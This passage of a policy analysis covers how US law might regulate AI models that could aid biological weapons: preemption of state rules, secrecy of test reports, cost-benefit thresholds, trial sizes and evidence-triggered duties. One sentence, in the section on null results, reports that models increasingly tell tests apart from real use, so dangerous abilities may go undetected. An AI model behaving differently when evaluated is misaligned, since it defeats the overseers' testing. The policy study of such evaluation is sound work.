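The FRONTIER Act's ban on state incident-reporting rules could also leave small biological AI models with no such rules at all. The Act's duties apply only to general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, but the ban refers to "an AI model" of any size. The developer of a small protein-design tool could argue that no state may require it to report incidents, although federal law wouldn't require it to either. A state could reply that the bill covers only frontier models, but the wording leaves room for a dispute. Congress could prevent that dispute by displacing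 state duties only for models that the federal law covers.

Biology is one of the better cases for a strong national rule, because outbreaks can spread across state borders. Even Fiefia, the Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Until Congress acts, states have good reason to keep their laws. The administration has tried to challenge those laws without a new statute, through a Justice Department task force and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

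### Keeping dangerous test results secret

A full test report could guide an attacker, so the FRONTIER Act, like California's law, would let a company remove sensitive details from the public version if it explains what it removed and why. The bill would also make the company send the government an unredacted copy, which California does not require. Auditors might have to read sensitive records on the company's premises without taking notes or copies. If an official thought the company had removed too much from an evaluator's report, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have 30 days to settle the matter and could examine the full version privately.

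The bill protects the reports less once they leave the company. It exempts evaluators' reports held by the federal government from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. But that exemption doesn't mention incident reports, which would depend on the act's general exceptions. State attorneys general could also choose to receive both kinds of report, and the bill doesn't address state public-records laws. It would be safer to give state officials only the findings they need to enforce the law and keep the questions and answers in one secure federal facility.

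Courts need the evidence too, because a developer can't challenge an order without knowing the reasons for it. At the FRONTIER Act's hearing, the Secretary would have to give the company everything the order relied on, with no exception for classified intelligence. An official might then hold back an order to protect a secret source inside a terrorist group. Congress could let the company's lawyers see classified evidence if they have security clearance, while the company itself gets a summary. The judge could read the full test results in private, with help from a cleared biologist whom neither side had hired, and publish a ruling that leaves out the dangerous details.

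## Writing a law that tightens or loosens with the evidence

The evidence on AI and biological weapons will probably have changed a year after a law passes. New trials might show that chatbots help beginners a great deal in the laboratory, or that they still help very little. A bill can state in advance which findings would make its duties stricter or lighter, so that Congress doesn't need to pass a new law each time the evidence changes. Legislators must still decide how much to require at the start, while the evidence is incomplete.

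### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI models improve quickly while evidence of their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. An October 2025 update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes the evidence on AI and biological weapons as "limited and contested" and notes that many studies lack peer review or independent replication.

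*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by seventeen researchers, says that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a mistaken law may do more harm than good. The select agent list's long-lived controls on brucellosis bacteria are an example of such harm in biology. Some supporters of waiting, such as the investor Martin Casado, would make new rules only once researchers understand how much AI adds to the risks computers already pose. For chatbots and biology, the best available evidence is the 2025 laboratory trial, which found little measurable uplift.

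*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best case for acting early. It argues that a government that demands proof before making any rules may never get it. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records could help someone sue. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

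Direct evidence is also hard to get in biology. According to the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the real-world effect of AI on biological weapons remains unclear, partly because governments keep evidence about attackers secret and often prohibit the relevant tests. Researchers cannot measure the risk by having volunteers try to make a pandemic virus, so legislators who insist on direct proof may get it only from an attack.

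Casper and colleagues also report that five of the statement's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, such as publishing its weights. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one by February 2025, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several more, mostly for large developers of general-purpose models.

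Given this distinction, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since registering a model is hardly "highly committal". But some process rules are a serious burden. A required full set of biological tests could stop a university group from releasing its model, though Casper and colleagues are right that the burden of some unnecessary paperwork is practically negligible if that means a short form. Some substantive decisions also can't wait for more evidence, above all whether to let a developer publish a model's weights.

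### When a restriction is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what legislators would have to believe to support a restriction. It is worthwhile if:

reduction in the yearly probability of a disaster × harm of the disaster > yearly cost of the restriction

Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction costs $1 billion a year in lost research and administration, and that a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. The reduction depends on how much risk the models add and what share of it the restriction prevents.

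Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the extra risk from individuals and very small groups. He imagined AI that enables an additional 10 percent of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make viruses as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, his central estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

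Other estimates are broadly similar. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's work, and their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. Their median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimates were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

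This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the institute helped run Righetti's survey and all of the numbers rest on judgement. His 90 percent ranges are also wide and overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI abilities and from 0.15 to 13 percent with them. The estimates describe what would follow if models gained certain abilities, and are not evidence that models have them.

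The table applies the calculation to a restriction that costs $1 billion a year. The extra risk in the first two rows is Righetti's central estimate, and the other inputs are invented.

| Extra yearly risk from models | Share the restriction prevents | Harm of one disaster | Expected benefit a year | Worth $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 percentage points | 20% | $1 trillion | $1.7 billion | Yes |
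| 0.85 percentage points | 5% | $1 trillion | $425 million | No |
| 0.1 percentage points | 20% | $1 trillion | $200 million | No |
| 0.1 percentage points | 20% | $10 trillion | $2 billion | Yes |
| 0.01 percentage points | 20% | $10 trillion | $200 million | No |

The share of the extra risk that a restriction prevents matters as much as the size of that risk. In the first row, the restriction must prevent about 12 percent of the extra risk to break even. A rule that restricts one model while people can download a similar one might not prevent that much. With Righetti's own figure of $100 billion a year, preventing 1 percent would be enough, because he assumes a much deadlier epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

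Cheap measures justify their cost under far more pessimistic assumptions about their usefulness. A registration and testing program that cost $20 million a year would break even if models added only 0.01 percentage points of risk, the program prevented a fifth of that risk, and a disaster did $1 trillion of harm. This supports starting with process rules for many models and reserving expensive restrictions for models shown to have dangerous capabilities.

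### Companies' own if-then commitments

AI companies already use a version of this approach. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if its model reaches a certain capability, it will add certain protections before going further. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That year several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests had not proved that the models could meaningfully help novices make weapons, but could not rule it out either.

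OpenAI's "High" rating and Anthropic's CB-1 come from frameworks of this kind. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for severe harm at $100 billion, and Righetti concludes that his scenario would reach it.

Anthropic had gone further by promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version of its policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition depends on the company's lead rather than on its model's test results.

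The revision is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. Under a voluntary framework, the developer decides whether the condition for acting has been met and can change what it promised to do in response. A statute can take both decisions away from the developer and apply the same rule to its rivals. The companies' low standard of proof is still worth copying for less burdensome duties. If tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the law could require more testing and better safeguards, but a long ban on release should require stronger evidence.

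### Legal devices for changing the duties

A statute can build in change in six main ways.

| Device | Who decides | What counts as proof | How someone could capture it | How it could go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence trigger | CAISI, after outside scientists check the finding | A result defined in the statute, such as a gain in a randomised trial | Developers avoid studies that might produce the result | The defined test stops reflecting how people use AI |
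| List reviewed every six months | CAISI | Published studies and confidential test results | Companies overwhelm the staff with favourable material | CAISI skips reviews or renews the list unread |
| Sunset clause | Congress | Nothing beyond enough votes | Opponents of the law prevent a vote | Congress renews the law out of habit |
| Automatic review | Independent reviewers, then the agency | Evidence that the statute tells them to consider | Officials pick sympathetic reviewers | The agency ignores the report |
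| Temporary order | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a court | Test results for a particular model | Officials use orders to help or punish a company | Officials keep renewing an order on old results |
| Duty to fund studies | CAISI chooses the question, and independent scientists run the study | Results from a design published in advance | Developers influence the tasks or withhold their best model | Better models come out before the results |

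An evidence trigger is the most direct of these. Righetti would treat his scenario as real once a randomised trial found the 10-point gain and an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. A statute could use the same trial design, with a harmless virus in place of influenza.

The statute would also have to specify how certain the result must be. Suppose 300 people have an AI model and 300 have only the internet, and 15 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second complete the work. The best estimate is a gain of 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15. The developer would dispute CAISI's conclusion that the model had reached the threshold, arguing that nobody had proved it. Congress could settle this by accepting the best estimate, as long as the whole interval is above zero.

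A bill should define several findings, each with its own consequence, because a single trigger would miss a lot. SecureBio expects biological danger to increase along a spectrum, without a single clear line. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, adds that there is no comprehensive understanding of which biological outcomes are concerning, which makes safeguards harder to design and test. SecureBio also leaves open who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The bill should give CAISI 30 days to declare whether a study has met one of the defined findings. If CAISI makes no declaration by then, the outside scientists' judgement could take effect.

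The list of capabilities of concern can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when drafting the triggers. Pannu wants CAISI to reassess it at least every six months, and more often if the technology moves faster. She also wants Congress to specify enough money and staff for these reviews. Those resources matter because a legal deadline alone did not keep the Agriculture Department's list reviews on time. If CAISI missed two reviews in a row, the law could give the next one to a panel of outside scientists.

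Frequent reviews give companies many chances to influence the list. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. A small CAISI team could receive thousands of pages from one developer a week before a deadline. The agency could limit the length of submissions, require companies to include unfavourable results, and pay independent scientists to reply.

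A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years. Sunset clauses protect researchers from rules that outlast their purpose, but a divided Congress may fail to renew a useful law for reasons unrelated to biology. They suit restrictions on release better than duties to test and report, because Congress needs the evidence from testing and reporting to decide whether to renew the restrictions.

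Automatic reviews keep rules from expiring suddenly, but officials can shelve the result or miss the deadline, as the White House did with its DNA synthesis policy. To discourage delay, a law can set a default for late reviews. For example, a restriction could expire 90 days after a missed deadline, while a duty to test could continue. Legislators would then still have information from testing.

Temporary orders are useful when one model poses a danger that a general rule doesn't cover. The June 2026 action against Anthropic's models shows how such orders can go wrong. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and it kept the right to reimpose the restrictions after lifting them. The threat to the company therefore had no end date. A better law would make orders expire automatically and require new test results to renew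 them.

The duty to fund studies is probably the best value of the six. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. At that rate, a trial of 600 people would cost about $7.5 million. If its results had a one-in-ten chance of letting Congress drop an unnecessary restriction that costs $1 billion a year, the expected saving would be $100 million a year. Developers could pay through a fee and would have to supply their current models without safeguards, but they shouldn't choose the scientists. To keep up with new releases, the scientists could recruit people in waves and give each wave the latest model.

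### What a null result means

People often say there is "no evidence of risk" both when a study has produced a null result, meaning it found no clear effect, and when nobody has done a study. A law has to treat these cases differently.

The strongest evidence of progress would be a large trial in which people using a current model succeed in the laboratory more often than people without one. For biological AI models, it would be designs that work reliably when laboratories independent of the developer make them, using harmless targets. High scores on written tests are weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk.

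Evidence of absence requires more than a failure to find an effect. A trial must be large enough to rule out any gain that legislators would care about. If models truly make no difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the success rate, and d is the smallest gain that the trial must rule out. The other two numbers give the trial an 80 percent chance of ruling out that gain with 95 percent confidence. With a success rate of 6.6 percent, as in the internet group of Hong's trial, ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 300 people per group, and ruling out a gain of 2 points takes about 1,900.

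Hong's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group. Its results are compatible with a gain of up to about 7 or 11 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. Righetti's 10-point threshold falls between those figures, so a statute should name the method as well as the threshold.

No one has yet tested how much biological AI models help skilled teams, and a null result for novices using chatbots doesn't answer that question. A null result for models from 2025 also doesn't show what models from 2027 can do, but it can justify lighter duties for the 2025 models and for newer ones that score no higher on the same tests.

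A drop in test scores is also ambiguous, because it may reflect the refusals that SecureBio noted. Only tests of models without safeguards can show that ability has stalled, and even those could mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

| Finding | Models covered | Testing | Power to block |
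|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial with current models finds a substantial gain | Add models of similar ability | Require full tests | Allow delay until safeguards work |
| A large trial with current models rules out a substantial gain | No change | Shorten tests for models that are no more capable | Let it lapse for those models |
| A small trial finds no clear difference | No change | Fund a larger trial | No change |
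| A large trial with old models rules out a substantial gain | Release the old models from most duties | Repeat the trial with current models | No change for newer models |
| Nobody has studied the question | No change | Fund a study | No change |
| Models are capable, but their safeguards work | No change | Keep testing the safeguards | Allow hosted use, but not open weights |

### One statute, two histories

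A hypothetical statute shows how these rules might work together. The two-stage assessment determines which general-purpose and biological AI models it covers. Developers must run a short set of tests on every model that goes to the second stage, and a full set if doubt remains. If a model gives substantial help with a listed capability and its safeguards don't reliably prevent misuse, the Commerce Department can delay its release for 30 days and renew the delay once. CAISI must fund laboratory trials with novices and a separate study of skilled teams that use biological AI models.

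The statute has three triggers:

- If a trial finds a gain of at least 10 percentage points, with the whole confidence interval above zero, stricter rules apply to general-purpose models that score as high as those in the trial.
- If two independent laboratories find that at least 30 percent of a biological AI model's designs for harmless viruses work, stricter rules apply to that model and similar ones.
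- If two trials in a row, each with current models, rule out a gain of 5 points, the rules loosen for general-purpose models that score no higher than those in the trials.

Incident reporting and DNA synthesis screening continue unchanged in both histories, since they are useful whatever the trials find.

In the first scenario, the models turn out to be dangerous. At month 12, a trial with 300 people in each group finds that 17 percent of those with models complete the laboratory work, compared with 5 percent of those without. The gain is 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 17. At month 18, two laboratories confirm that 40 percent of a biological AI model's designs work.

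| Duty | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that the two-stage assessment flags | CAISI adds one capability to the list | No change | Small biological AI models with similar design ability join | CAISI removes a capability that nobody has demonstrated |
| Tests before release | Short set, then full set if doubt remains | No change | Full set for general-purpose models as capable as those in the trial | Full set for similar biological AI models too | No change |
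| Delay of release | Up to 60 days in total | No change | For those general-purpose models, until safeguards work, with a review every 90 days | The same for similar biological AI models | Each delay ends unless new tests support it |
| Access and weights | Open unless an assessment finds danger | No change | Verified users only for risky functions, and no new open weights at this level | Hosted use for similar biological AI models | Faster approval for vaccine researchers |
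| Funded studies | Novice trial and skilled-team study begin | Both continue | A repeat trial with newer models begins | Tests of safeguards begin | The repeat trial and skilled-team study report |

The alarm in this history could be false. The biological AI model designed harmless viruses, and it may be much worse at designing ones that infect people, as Evo 2 was. The novices worked in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed, so the trial may be weak evidence of what someone could do alone. Researchers would then lose access to useful models for a small gain in safety. The skilled-team study could correct this mistake if it also compared the model's predictions with published measurements of proteins from viruses that infect people, which would not require making a new virus.

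The opposite mistake would be to impose restrictions too late. Developers could lawfully publish capable models during the first year, and by month 12 copies might be on thousands of computers. The new restrictions would affect only later models, so the duties in the table would look strict but not cover the most accessible models. Officials could reduce that risk by using the initial 60 days to test any model whose weights the developer planned to publish, starting with the most capable.

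In the second history, the large trials show little benefit from the models. At month 12, 7 percent of people with models complete the work, compared with 6 percent of those without. With 300 people in each group, the result rules out a gain above about 4.3 percentage points. At month 18, in a second trial with newer models, 6 percent of each group complete the work, which rules out a gain above about 3.2 points. The skilled-team study is late because its organisers can't recruit enough experts.

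| Duty | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that the two-stage assessment flags | CAISI removes one vague capability from the list | No change | No change | Models that newer ones have replaced leave the law's testing rules |
| Tests before release | Short set, then full set if doubt remains | No change | No change, because the trigger needs two trials | Short set only for general-purpose models that score no higher than those in the trials | No change |
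| Delay of release | Up to 60 days in total | No change | No change | Ends for those general-purpose models, but continues for biological AI models | Continues for biological AI models for at most 12 months without new evidence |
| Access and weights | Open unless an assessment finds danger | No change | No change | Those general-purpose models may be open | No change for biological AI models |
| Funded studies | Novice trial and skilled-team study begin | Both continue | A second novice trial with newer models begins | Smaller yearly trials replace the large ones | The skilled-team study gets more money and a final deadline |

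The 12-month limit on delays for biological AI models stops officials from keeping a restriction for years by never finishing the study that might end it. But a developer could benefit from the limit by obstructing the study, so it should not apply to a developer that withheld its model from the scientists.

Despite this history, there could be a real danger that the trials were too small to detect. Righetti assumes that about 20 million people have bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, not counting those with doctorates in laboratory biology. A gain of one percentage point would enable 200,000 more of them to make a virus. Hardly any would want to, but the second trial couldn't rule out a gain three times that size. Participants also had no strong reason to keep trying after a failure, while an attacker might persist for years.

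Loosening the rules on open weights at month 18 is the riskiest decision in either history, because officials can't recall weights once they are released. Better laboratory robots or AI agents might later make the same weights far more useful to a novice. Congress could set a higher standard of proof for that step, such as ruling out a gain of 2 points. That would take a study with 1,900 people in each group, which would cost about $47 million at the per-person cost of Hong's trial. Until someone had paid for the study, developers could still offer the models through their own servers.
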